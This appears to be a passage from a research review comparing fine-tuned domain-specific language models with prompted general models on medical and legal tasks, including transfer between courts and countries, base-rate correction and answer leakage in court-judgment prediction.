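The parent model's score with the shared prompt, G(p*), can't be higher than its best score, so using the shared prompt can only increase the measured gain or leave it unchanged. Suppose the medical model and its parent each score 70% with their own best format and 60% with the other's. They are equally good, but if both are tested with the medical model's best format, the medical model appears to lead by ten points.

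Clinical-Camel's results against its parent model depended on how the prompts were chosen. With three examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won on none of the medical knowledge datasets and lost on 36.4%. When Jeong and colleagues gave the parent the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won on 54.5% and lost on none. For one set of questions, the formats chosen for the two models differed mainly in punctuation. One marked the question with asterisks and an equals sign, and the other with hash marks and a colon.

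Ignoring statistical uncertainty inflates wins further. The medical models' win rate on medical knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when prompts were chosen only for the medical models and any difference in accuracy counted as a win or loss. Part of that rise comes from dropping the statistical test, because ties then become wins or losses. Two equally good models would each win about half the time.

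### Newer medical models

Later medical models have done better against the general models they were tuned from. *MeditronFO* (2026) tuned six general models on one medical collection and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three improved by 3.3 to 5.3 points, and the other three changed by less than a point, which was within the margin of error. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models and found gains over their parent models on most datasets. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat one of the medical models on one part of the benchmark (0.559 against 0.552) but lost to it on another (0.413 against 0.476).

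*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared MedGemma 4B with its parent, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,273 MedQA questions. The medical version got 53.3% right and the parent 46.4%. Both models used the same prompt template, so some of the gap could be due to the prompt. Even with medical training, the small model scored far below the 90.2% that GPT-4, a large general model, reached with Medprompt in 2023.

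Recent results also count against specialisation. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was worse at interpreting medical jargon than the general version.

### Legal models

The legal evidence against adapting a model to a whole field is at least as strong. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reports that its legal models beat GPT-4, Llama 3 and their Mixtral parents on a version of LegalBench, although they follow general instructions slightly less well. On the CaselawQA benchmark of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, however, SaulLM-54B scored 47%, only four points above its parent and 12 points below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller general model. Better prompts might have helped SaulLM-54B, but the more basic problem was probably that its parent was weak at this task and legal training made up little of the difference.

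*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The benchmark has twelve tasks, including exam questions, classifying disputes and analysing cases. The best of the earlier Chinese legal models averaged 0.29, while the best general models, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-turbo, averaged 0.61. The team also used LoRA to tune Qwen2.5-7B on 51,236 labour-law examples. The resulting model, LaborLawLLM, averaged 0.68, up from 0.51 before tuning.

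The earlier legal models may have done badly because they were built on older, weaker general models. Lan and colleagues did not test those general models, so the 0.29 shows how quickly a specialised model can become obsolete, but not that legal training was useless.

LaborLawLLM's lead comes entirely from five tasks with short answers in a fixed form: answering two kinds of exam question, and identifying the type of dispute, the types of compensation and the names of the parties.

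| Average score | LaborLawLLM | Qwen2.5-7B (parent) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with short fixed answers | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Seven other tasks | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| All twelve tasks | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on the other seven tasks, such as analysing a case or summarising the points in dispute. LaborLawLLM scored below its parent model on three of them. It got a perfect score on one set of exam questions, where its parent scored 0.70, but national exam questions circulate widely, so the training data may have contained some of the test questions.

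Newer Chinese models have narrowed the gap from the other direction. *ChJGBench* (2026) tests how well models write court judgments. In criminal cases, LegalOne, a recent legal model, scored about as well as leading general models:

| Score in criminal cases | Charge | Applicable law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (older legal model) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| LegalOne (newer legal model) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
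| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Nearly every recent model predicts the charge correctly, so specialised training can add little on that task. The fine depends more on a judge's discretion, and is hard for both general and specialised models to predict.

### Small tuned models against current general models

There are still few comparisons with recent commercial models, and their results are close. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, trained models to tell which of four mental health forums on Reddit a post came from. The forum's name served as the label, so the task is at best a stand-in for diagnosis. They also tested most of the models on posts with the names of the conditions deleted, because 69% of posts in the anxiety forum contain "anxiety" or a related word.

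| F1 score for anxiety | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 0.846 | not tested |
| MentalBERT, tuned as a classifier | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned with LoRA | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, untuned | 0.806 | 0.720 |

On the original posts, the tuned Qwen model beat one commercial model and lost to the other. GPT-5.6 Luna would probably have done better with a prompt that controlled its output more tightly, since 15% of its answers matched none of the four labels and counted as wrong.

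Deleting the condition names from the posts hurt the tuned Qwen model most. Huynh and Pham suggest that training on these posts made it rely on the names, though they did not test the untuned Qwen model for comparison. An early-warning system is most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition, so a general model may be the better choice even when a tuned model scores slightly higher on the usual test.

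In patent classification, a tuned model still did slightly better than a general one. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) used two sets of labels, one public and one internal to their employer, the information company Clarivate. In a 2026 revision of *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, they report that Claude Opus 4.6, with five solved examples in its prompt, scored 3.7 points below a tuned model with 3 billion weights on one set and 3.3 points below it on the other. Five examples can convey only part of a labelling scheme, so a longer prompt might have closed some of the gap.

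### Cost and privacy

Tuning is worthwhile only if a lead of three or four points justifies the work. The computing is cheap. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) reports spending $29 to produce a 3-billion-parameter model for US immigration law: $18 for Claude to write about 17,000 questions and answers, $10 for two hours of training and $1 for storage. However, a model trained on Claude's answers can learn Claude's mistakes, and labels from experts cost more than the computing.

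General models have become cheap to use. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the price of input text fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested models on 34 text classification tasks from political science. Making 16,425 predictions cost about $71 with GPT-5.5 and $4 with the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.5 had an average F1 score of 0.660, and GPT-5.4 nano had 0.632.

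Those prices allow a rough estimate of when tuning pays for itself. Labelling a thousand cases takes about 42 hours, which would cost $840 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, and training adds $10. GPT-5.5 costs about 0.43 cents per prediction, so even if the tuned model cost nothing to run, it would recover that $850 only after about 200,000 predictions. Compared with GPT-5.4 nano, it would need about 3.5 million. The break-even point would come sooner for court opinions, which are much longer than most texts in such tests and so cost more to process. Still, for a study of a few thousand cases, tuning would have to be justified by accuracy or privacy.

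At very large volumes, the cost of running the model matters more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

A hospital or law firm that can't share files with outside companies because of privacy rules needs a model that runs on its own computers, but this could be an open-weight general model instead of a tuned one. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* found that such models often match commercial ones. Privacy rules are a reason to tune mainly when the organisation's hardware can run only a small model, because small models usually gain more from tuning.

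### Public knowledge and local conventions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks as alike. Some tasks require only public knowledge that a large general model has probably learned, such as the symptoms of a disease or the definition of theft in a national criminal code. But when the answer depends on a convention within one organisation or research project, the model can't apply that convention unless someone provides rules or examples. Conventions of this kind account for much of the lead held by Lawma, the model tuned on coded US court opinions.

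*Validate Your Authority* (2026) examines how commercial publishers label precedents in citators, the services lawyers use to check how later courts have treated a case. The labels distinguish, for example, between a case that a later court "criticized" and one that it "questioned". General models did better on broad categories than on these fine distinctions, which may make little practical difference to a lawyer. A publisher that wanted to reproduce its own labels would still need a model that had learned them.

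The patent results don't fully fit this explanation. The tuned model's lead was about the same on Clarivate's internal labels as on the public ones, although a general model should be at a greater disadvantage on the internal ones. People may apply even a public classification scheme in ways that are easier to learn from thousands of examples than from a description.

The argument also depends on whether labelled cases exist, because tuning needs them. A law firm with no labels for a new question has to start with a prompt. If it has a few hundred labelled cases, it can tune a small model on some and use the rest to compare that model with a well-prompted general one. Supporters of general models would use the labelled cases to improve the prompt instead. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec did this successfully, but they had a codebook whose rules they could write into a program. It is much less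 clear that this would work where experts apply a convention consistently but can't explain it.

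## Whether gains survive a move to another court or country

Labels for a second court cost about as much as labels for the first, so anyone who has tuned a model on decisions from one court will be tempted to use it on another. Most results so far don't show whether this works, because the test cases came from the same courts as the training cases.

### From the appeals courts to the Supreme Court

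In the cleanest test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on the appeals-court tasks alone, going through the training data once, and checked its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks during training. After a fifth of the training, Supreme Court accuracy had risen by 18.8 points. It then fell and levelled off at 11.3 points above the untuned model, even though accuracy on the appeals-court tasks kept rising.

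The final model scored 51.6% on the Supreme Court tasks. Lawma 8B, which had trained on both courts, scored 82.4%. If the paper averages its scores in the same way throughout, the untuned model started at about 40%, and transfer supplied only about a quarter of the gain that came from training on both courts. (The comparison is slightly uneven, since Lawma 8B trained for three passes and started from a newer version of Llama.)

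Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between the two sets of tasks, but they don't explain the later fall. A likely reason is that the model first learns skills that help in both courts, such as finding the relevant passage in a long opinion, answering with a single letter and applying the codebook's idea of a "liberal" outcome. Later training teaches it more about the appeals-court labels, including how often each answer occurs. Some of that is wrong for the Supreme Court, which reverses most of the rulings it reviews, whereas the appeals courts uphold most of theirs.

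Stopping training early would have preserved the extra 7.5 points. But knowing when to stop requires testing the model on labelled Supreme Court cases, and someone who has those could train on them instead. The 18.8-point gain also overstates the benefit because it was picked afterwards as the highest point on the curve.

This was a legally easy move, since both courts apply US federal law and write in English, and the two codebooks contain many similar questions. But the questions were not identical, so the 31-point gap between the two models reflects new tasks as well as a new court. Separate scores for the questions included in both databases, such as the ideological direction of a ruling, would show how much the change of court matters.

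### Swiss appeals and Indian cases

Older studies tested bigger moves, but they used encoders, which are small language models trained as conventional classifiers. These studies predate the general use of instruction-tuned models, so their results are only a rough guide to how such models would perform.

The broadest study is *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022). It covers 85,000 appeals to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, written in German, French or Italian. Given the facts of a case, the model predicts whether the court approved the appeal at least in part, which happened about 20% of the time. Always predicting dismissal would therefore give a macro-F1 of about 44 out of 100, and guessing at random in the right proportions would give about 50.

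| Macro-F1 by training data | German cases | French cases | Italian cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| The other two languages only | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| All three languages | 68.9 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| All three, plus machine translations of each case | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| The same, plus translated Indian cases | 70.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Translated Indian cases only | 50.4 | 47.9 | 49.5 |

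Leaving the target language out of training lowered scores by about ten points in German and eleven in French. It raised scores in Italian, because there were only about 3,000 Italian training cases and nearly 20 times as many in the other two languages. Training on many cases in other languages can therefore work better than training on far fewer in the target language, at least when the court and the law stay the same.

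The last row is the only test of a move between countries. Niklaus and colleagues translated about 30,000 cases from India's Supreme Court into the three Swiss languages and trained a model on those alone. That model did no better on Swiss appeals than random guessing. Adding the Indian cases to the Swiss ones raised the scores slightly, by 0.3 points in German and French and 1.4 in Italian. Niklaus and colleagues think this was mostly because the model had more cases to learn from, and not because the two legal systems are alike. They didn't test that explanation by adding the same number of cases of some other kind instead.

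They also grouped the Swiss appeals by origin, into seven regions and a group of federal cases. For six of the eight groups, a model trained on another group beat the one trained on the group itself, and a model trained on all eight groups beat every group's own model. The same court decided all of these appeals, so the experiment can't show how well a model would transfer between courts with different judges, such as from Zurich's courts to Geneva's.

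Changing the area of law lowered scores more. A model trained on civil appeals scored 64.2 on civil cases but only 45.5 on criminal ones, and a model trained on criminal appeals scored 84.5 on criminal cases and 40.8 on public law. Training on all four areas at once gave results about as good as the specialised models' or better in every area. Training on the target area seems to have mattered a great deal, while adding other areas did little harm.

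### New articles at the European Court of Human Rights

Courts in different countries apply different rules. Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*, imitated this difference within a single court. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated an article of the European Convention, such as the right to a fair trial or the ban on torture. Their encoder took the facts of a case and the text of one article as input and predicted whether the court had found a violation of that article. They split ten articles into two groups of five, trained on one group and tested on the other.

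On articles from the training group, macro-F1 was 63.6 in one direction and 67.8 in the other, but on the new articles it was 3.1 and 5.8. The model was given the text of each new article, but it had not learned to apply an unfamiliar rule to a set of facts.

Santosh and colleagues then included the new articles in training, paired with case facts but without the outcomes. They also penalised the model for internal representations that revealed which article it had been given, hoping it would learn to compare facts with rules in a way that works for any article. This raised the scores on new articles to between 9.5 and 15.2, still far below those on familiar ones.

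Transfer was better when the rules were related. For a test on the right to property, a legal expert on the team chose the rights to a fair trial and to private life as related articles, and the right to life, the ban on torture and the right to liberty as unrelated ones. With the more effective of the two training methods, the related articles gave a macro-F1 of 62 and the unrelated ones 34, from training sets of similar size. (These scores seem to average over "violation" and "no violation", so they are not comparable with the earlier ones, which average over articles.)

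A current language model's performance would probably not drop this much, because its pretraining data covers each of these rights extensively. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that what a model learns from the training labels themselves will transfer, since most of what this model learned from outcomes under one set of rules was useless under another, even with the same court and type of document.

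### Language models tuned in one country and tested in another

There is very little evidence on newer models. *LawInstruct* used data from 17 jurisdictions but tested only in English, and the models tuned on the Indian appeals in PredEx were tested only on Indian cases. No published study appears to have tuned a generative language model on one country's court outcomes and then tested it on another's.

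The closest study of transfer between countries is *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, by Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026). They trained reward models, which score other models' answers instead of predicting outcomes. Each training example had a question, retrieved legal passages, a better answer and a worse one, and training raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The legal examples came from a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, while the test questions covered US housing statutes and the US bar exam.

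| Share of pairs where the model preferred the right answer | Housing, before | Housing, after | Bar exam, before | Bar exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 54.2% | 70.4% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 60.7% | 61.5% |

Only Ministral's 16-point gain on housing questions is clearly more than chance. Before training, the model answered "yes" to nearly every housing question, so it was right on all the questions where the correct answer was yes and 0.3% of those where it was no. After training, it was right on 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions. Training removed this bias towards "yes", but the model must also have become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, because otherwise the average of the two figures would have stayed near 50%.

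Training on Victorian law probably contributed little to the gain on the US housing questions. The training data also included general, non-legal examples, and in an earlier test on Victorian questions, training on these alone had worked better than training on the original legal examples alone. Franzone and colleagues did not try the US questions on a model trained without the Victorian data. The housing questions come with the relevant statute, so a model can answer them by reading carefully. Franzone and colleagues suggest that the habit of relying on the supplied text carries over more easily than legal reasoning specific to one country.

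In *From Query to Counsel* (2026), a system trained only on Chinese legal consultations beat both general and legal models on US legal questions. The sample had only 50 questions, and the system divides each problem among several cooperating agents, which may have helped regardless of the training data.

Older research has had more success transferring models that analyse the structure of documents. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) reviews studies in which models learned to divide judgments into sections, or to label each sentence's role, and could then do the same in other jurisdictions. This is plausible because judgments in many countries move from facts to reasoning to a decision, even where the laws differ.

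### What training on local law adds

Shao's *Semantic Specialization of Legal LLMs via Large-Scale Fine-Tuning on Jurisdictional MCQs* shows how much a model can gain within one jurisdiction, Taiwan. Shao tuned Breeze-7B, a Mandarin model, on either 5,000 or 70,000 multiple-choice questions used in Taiwanese legal education and professional exams. For the scores below, the model's answer is the option letter it gave the highest probability, not written text.

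| Accuracy | Untuned | 5,000 questions | 70,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese law | 40.7% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Taiwanese bar exam, 2023 | 48.6% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Taiwanese engineering questions | 49.8% | 49.3% | 45.8% |
| MMLU | 56.0% | 56.2% | 51.5% |

The smaller training set did not help. The larger one raised accuracy on Taiwanese law by about eight points. The 2.8-point gain on the bar exam could be due to chance, since the exam had only 300 questions.

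The 4.5-point fall on MMLU is a sign of damage outside the training field, but it doesn't show how the model's performance on American law changed. Shao describes MMLU as a legal benchmark, but the number of questions matches the well-known general test of that name, which covers 57 subjects in English, only a few of them legal.

When Shao prompted the models for written answers, all the scores rose with training, including MMLU, which went from 32% to 59%. The untuned model got only 10.6% of the bar exam right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to answer properly, as it did for some of the models tuned on Bangladeshi law.

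### Whether models keep legal systems apart

Training on several countries at once creates a different risk, that a model will apply one country's rule in another. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership in China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

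*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,149 questions about how three legal systems treat the same facts. Some questions are about one named jurisdiction. In others, the model must match each of three conclusions to the right jurisdiction, and the answer counts as correct only if all three matches are right.

| Accuracy | One jurisdiction | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
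| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% | 12.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but often attach them to the wrong country. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, a problem with the form of the answers seems a more likely explanation. GPT-5.6 matched each single jurisdiction correctly about as often as it matched all three, so it seems to have got every match wrong on at least two-fifths of the questions. A model that mixed up two countries would usually still get the third right. Yang and colleagues also kept only questions on which three checking models agreed, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it would be strange for the next versions to fail more than half of them.

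The results for smaller models are easier to believe. Llama 3.3 70B matched 78% of the Californian conclusions correctly but only 42% of the Chinese ones. On questions about one jurisdiction, Qwen3 8B scored 95% for China, 90% for California and 57% for Germany. A developer tuning a smaller model can't assume it knows every country's law equally well. Tuning some smaller models on CrossLex with LoRA improved their citations of legal sources, but Yang and colleagues tested them on the same three legal systems.

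One way to prevent mix-ups is to give each country its own set of added weights. *ProMALex* (Santosh and Elganayni, 2025) does this only in part of the model. It uses the original model to measure how similar the countries' court decisions are, then arranges the countries in a tree with similar ones on neighbouring branches. In the model's early layers, all countries share one LoRA module. In later layers, the module splits along the branches of the tree until each country has its own. The total number of added weights per layer stays the same, and countries with more data get a larger share.

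They used continued pretraining, so they measured how well each model predicted the next token rather than outcomes. Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better.

| Average perplexity | Court decisions, five English-language collections | Court decisions, four European countries | Legislation, the first five jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
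| One shared module | 8.03 | 7.10 | 5.19 |
| A separate module for each | 7.84 | 6.40 | 5.72 |
| Shared early, separate later | 7.50 | 5.47 | 4.97 |

Separate modules beat a single shared one on court decisions, which suggests that data from different countries interferes in training. The single shared module did better on legislation, which none of the modules had trained on, so what the countries had in common was useful too. The combined design did best in all three columns. In English court decisions, it gave the correct next token about 7% more probability on average than full sharing did. Santosh and Elganayni used GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and did not check whether the lower perplexity leads to better predictions about cases. Their method needs training text from every country it serves, so it can cover several known countries but doesn't help with a new one.

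### When outcomes are rarer in the new court

Some failures after a move have nothing to do with law or language. Suppose a classifier identifies 80% of successful appeals (its sensitivity) and 80% of unsuccessful ones (its specificity), and both figures stay the same wherever it goes. These are its results on 1,000 appeals in three courts:

| Share of appeals that succeed | Correct predictions of success | Wrong predictions of success | Predictions of success that are right |
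|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Overall accuracy is 80% in every court, so checking accuracy alone would show no change. But in the third court, an appeal that is predicted to succeed will probably fail. The middle row uses the base rate of the Swiss appeals.

If the classifier gives probabilities, the correction is simple. Let π be the share of appeals that succeed in the training court, π′ the share in the new court, and p the model's probability of success. The corrected probability is

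p′ = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b], where a = π′/π and b = (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

When a model moves from a court where half of appeals succeed to one where a tenth succeed, a is 0.2 and b is 1.8. A prediction of 80% then becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. An appeal is still more likely to succeed than fail only if the model originally gave it more than a 90% chance.

Many courts publish the share of appeals that succeed. If a court doesn't, the model's own predictions can supply an estimate. With sensitivity s, specificity t and a share r of appeals that the classifier predicts will succeed,

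π′ = (r − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

In the third court, the classifier predicts success in 260 of 1,000 appeals, so the formula gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60, which is the correct 10%.

Both formulas assume that successful appeals look the same in the two courts, and that unsuccessful ones do too. A difference in the law breaks this assumption. Suppose the training country gives people two years to sue after an injury and the new country gives them six. The model has learned that claims filed three years after the injury almost always fail, and gives such a claim a 5% chance. If half of claims succeed in the first country and 60% in the second, the correction raises this only to about 7%, even though the claim is in time in the new country and may well be strong.

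No choice of base rate can solve this, because the formula keeps the cases in the same order, and the new law requires late claims to move up relative to others. The model needs either labelled cases from the new country, or the text of the new rule and the ability to apply it.

The failure of the Indian training data on Swiss appeals probably had a cause of this second kind. Half of the appeals in PredEx succeeded, so a model trained on Indian cases may well have learned to predict too many successes. But the hypothetical classifier above would have a macro-F1 of 74 with the Swiss base rate, far above the 50 or so that Niklaus and colleagues found, so a wrong base rate alone is unlikely to explain the low score. Differences in the law, the way judges describe facts, and translation could all have contributed.

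### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would compare several versions of one current language model on the same cases from country B:

- the untuned model, with a prompt chosen to suit country B
- the model tuned on cases from country A
- the model tuned on the same texts from country A with the outcomes shuffled at random
- the model tuned on an equal number of cases from country B

The shuffled version teaches the model the form of the answer and how often each outcome occurs in country A, but nothing about which cases succeed. If tuning on the real outcomes does no better than this in country B, only the form carried over. If it does better, the model has learned something about deciding cases that holds in both countries, and comparison with the fourth version shows how much of the possible gain it achieved. Running each version again with country B's statutes in the prompt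 would show whether a tuned model can apply country B's rules in place of country A's.

The score should not depend on base rates. One suitable measure is how often the model gives a randomly chosen successful appeal a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The researchers should also run the test from B to A, and repeat it with pairs of countries with similar legal systems and pairs with very different ones. Using cases decided after the model's pretraining ended would rule out the possibility that it remembers the results.

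The texts also need careful checking for answers that appear in them. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests general models on the same tasks using court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. On one Dutch task with two equally common answers, a program that only searched the document for the names of the answers was right 96% of the time. When Ovcharov hid those names, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. A tuned model could therefore appear to transfer between countries when it is only finding the answer in the text. The French outcome task avoids this problem by showing only the facts. Seven of the general models scored between 30% and 41% on it, while always giving the most common outcome would score 32%. Tuning could improve considerably on these scores if the facts contain enough information to predict the outcome.

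Much of the data for a first test already exists. The Swiss and Indian collections that Niklaus and colleagues used each contain tens of thousands of cases and record whether the appeal succeeded. With about 1,600 test cases per country, a real five-point difference in accuracy between two versions would be statistically significant roughly four times in five. The bar exam test of Franzone and colleagues had a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it was much too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

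## Whether gains survive a change in the documents

A model may have to work with unfamiliar documents even in the court it was tuned on. Lawyers want a forecast before or during a case, when they have claims, evidence and arguments, but most court-prediction datasets take the facts from the published judgment. There, the judge tends to stress the facts that support the decision and leave out those that didn't matter.

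### How a judgment gives away its outcome

Leakage, or information that gives away the answer, can remain in a judgment even after researchers have deleted the verdict. In this invented example, a tenant sues a landlord for a deposit of €900:

| Document | Text | Available before the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's claim | I left the flat clean, and the landlord has kept my deposit. | Yes |
| Landlord's defence | The tenant burned the kitchen worktop. | Yes |
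| Facts in the judgment | The landlord produced no photograph or invoice for the alleged burn. | No |
| Ruling | The landlord must repay €900. | No |

If a model has learned that courts write "alleged" and "produced no" about the losing side, it can predict the ruling from the third line without knowing any tenancy law. But a tenant who wants a forecast before the hearing has only the first two lines.

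Tuning makes this problem worse because it trains the model to use any cue that predicts the label. A general model that is only prompted may not use a judge's habits of phrasing, but one tuned on thousands of judgments probably will. Leakage can therefore inflate the measured gain from tuning as well as the final score.

*AnnoCaseLaw* shows how much the judge's own reasoning can help a model predict the outcome of a case. Law students marked the parts of 471 negligence appeals from three US states. Three general models then predicted whether the court had affirmed the lower court's decision, reversed it, or affirmed it in part and reversed it in part. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each outcome is.

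| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and history of the case | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus precedents | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus the judge's application of the law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The models score about 0.7 when only the ruling is deleted, but below 0.5 when the judge's reasoning is deleted too. The precedents didn't help, perhaps because the models knew too little about them. GPT-4o and Gemini could rarely say what those cases had decided when given only the citations. The facts still came from the opinions, but these accounts are probably less slanted than a trial judge's, because appeals courts generally don't reconsider the facts.

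Leakage can also come from how researchers collect documents. In the European court decisions that Ovcharov gathered, every Lithuanian text had a website header that listed the type of case. A simple keyword search identified the type of court 75% of the time with the header and 49% without it.

Ovcharov then hid the names of the possible answers in six tasks and retested nine general models. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task, but Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3 235B had led on one task and Mistral Large 3 on another when the names were visible, but Claude led on both, by 8.8 and 7.1 points, once they were hidden. A test that leaks answers can therefore make a weaker model look as good as a stronger one, which matters when researchers compare a small tuned model with a large general one.

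### Predicting from evidence instead of the judge's facts

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, measured how well models predict judgments without the judge's findings. Their dataset, LFPBench, covers 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, including unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. For each of the plaintiff's claims, a model predicts whether the court supported it fully, partly or not at all. A model that always answered "fully" would be right for 39% of claims.

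The study compared three inputs for predicting a ruling. The first was the claims with a list of the evidence, and the second was the claims with the facts the judge had found. For the third, the model first used the evidence to predict the facts the judge would find, then predicted the ruling from the evidence and those predicted facts.

| Accuracy | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Judge's facts |
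|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 Chinese 8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Average of these four general models | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| Average of two legal models | 33.2% | 29.5% | 32.7% |

Without the judge's facts, the general models' average accuracy fell by 3.7 points. (Liu and colleagues give the drop as 7.42%, which is relative to the original score.) Predicting the facts first made up 38.5% of the loss:

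(48.16 − 46.72) / (50.46 − 46.72) = 0.385

That average depends heavily on Qwen, which recovered 69% of its loss, while GPT-4o recovered 16%. The Chinese Llama model had no loss to recover.

A drop of 3.7 points matters because the models had only a small lead over always answering "fully". GPT-4o and Claude each lost over five points, nearly a third of that lead. The judge's facts helped GPT-4o most when the defendant had submitted no evidence, raising its accuracy by 11 points, compared with one point when both sides had submitted evidence. In the one-sided cases, the evidence list gives only the plaintiff's version, and the judge's findings show how much of it the court accepted.

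The test is still not a true forecast, because Liu and colleagues also took the evidence lists from the judgments. Prediction could be too easy if judges describe in detail only the evidence that mattered, or too hard because a one-line summary of a contract leaves out most of what a lawyer would read in it.

With lists of evidence, Claude's predictions also changed with the order of the items, a problem that a judge's orderly account of the facts doesn't raise. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff 2% of the time when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and 18% of the time when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17% of these cases. Real case files have no standard order, so a forecast could depend on how someone happened to arrange the documents.

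The two legal models, which are the most relevant to specialised tuning, both did worse than always answering "fully". The Chinese Llama model of the same size, with no legal specialisation, scored about 40%. Three other legal models followed instructions too poorly to be worth testing. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models couldn't handle long and conflicting evidence because developers had tuned them on short legal questions and answers. This fits LawInstruct's losses on contract tasks worded differently from those in its training data. However, none of the legal models was trained in this experiment to predict judgments from case facts, so the results don't show how much of a gain on judgments would carry over to evidence.

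### Realistic inputs in India

In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) gave models only the information India's Supreme Court would have had before deciding an appeal. A program sorted each judgment's sentences by role, so the team could start with the facts and add other material step by step.

| F1 score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 70B |
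|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.695 | 0.682 |
| Plus statutes and precedents | 0.696 | 0.709 |
| Plus the lower court's ruling | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Plus the lawyers' arguments | 0.737 | 0.722 |

The extra material helped both models, which worked from a prompt alone, by only about four points in total. The team also trained several small models as classifiers on the facts, and the best, InLegalBERT, scored 0.636.

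The ranking was reversed on PredEx, the other collection of Indian appeals, but there the trained classifier was given the end of each judgment, where the reasons lead up to the verdict. Training on labelled judgments may therefore help partly by teaching the classifier how judges write when they are about to allow or dismiss an appeal. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases, models and scores.

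GPT-3.5 may also have had an unfair advantage. The judgments date from 1947 to 2020 and came from a public website, so many of them could have been in its pretraining data. The "realistic" facts are still the judge's sentences, so they carry the same risk of slant as in the deposit example.

### From civil to criminal cases

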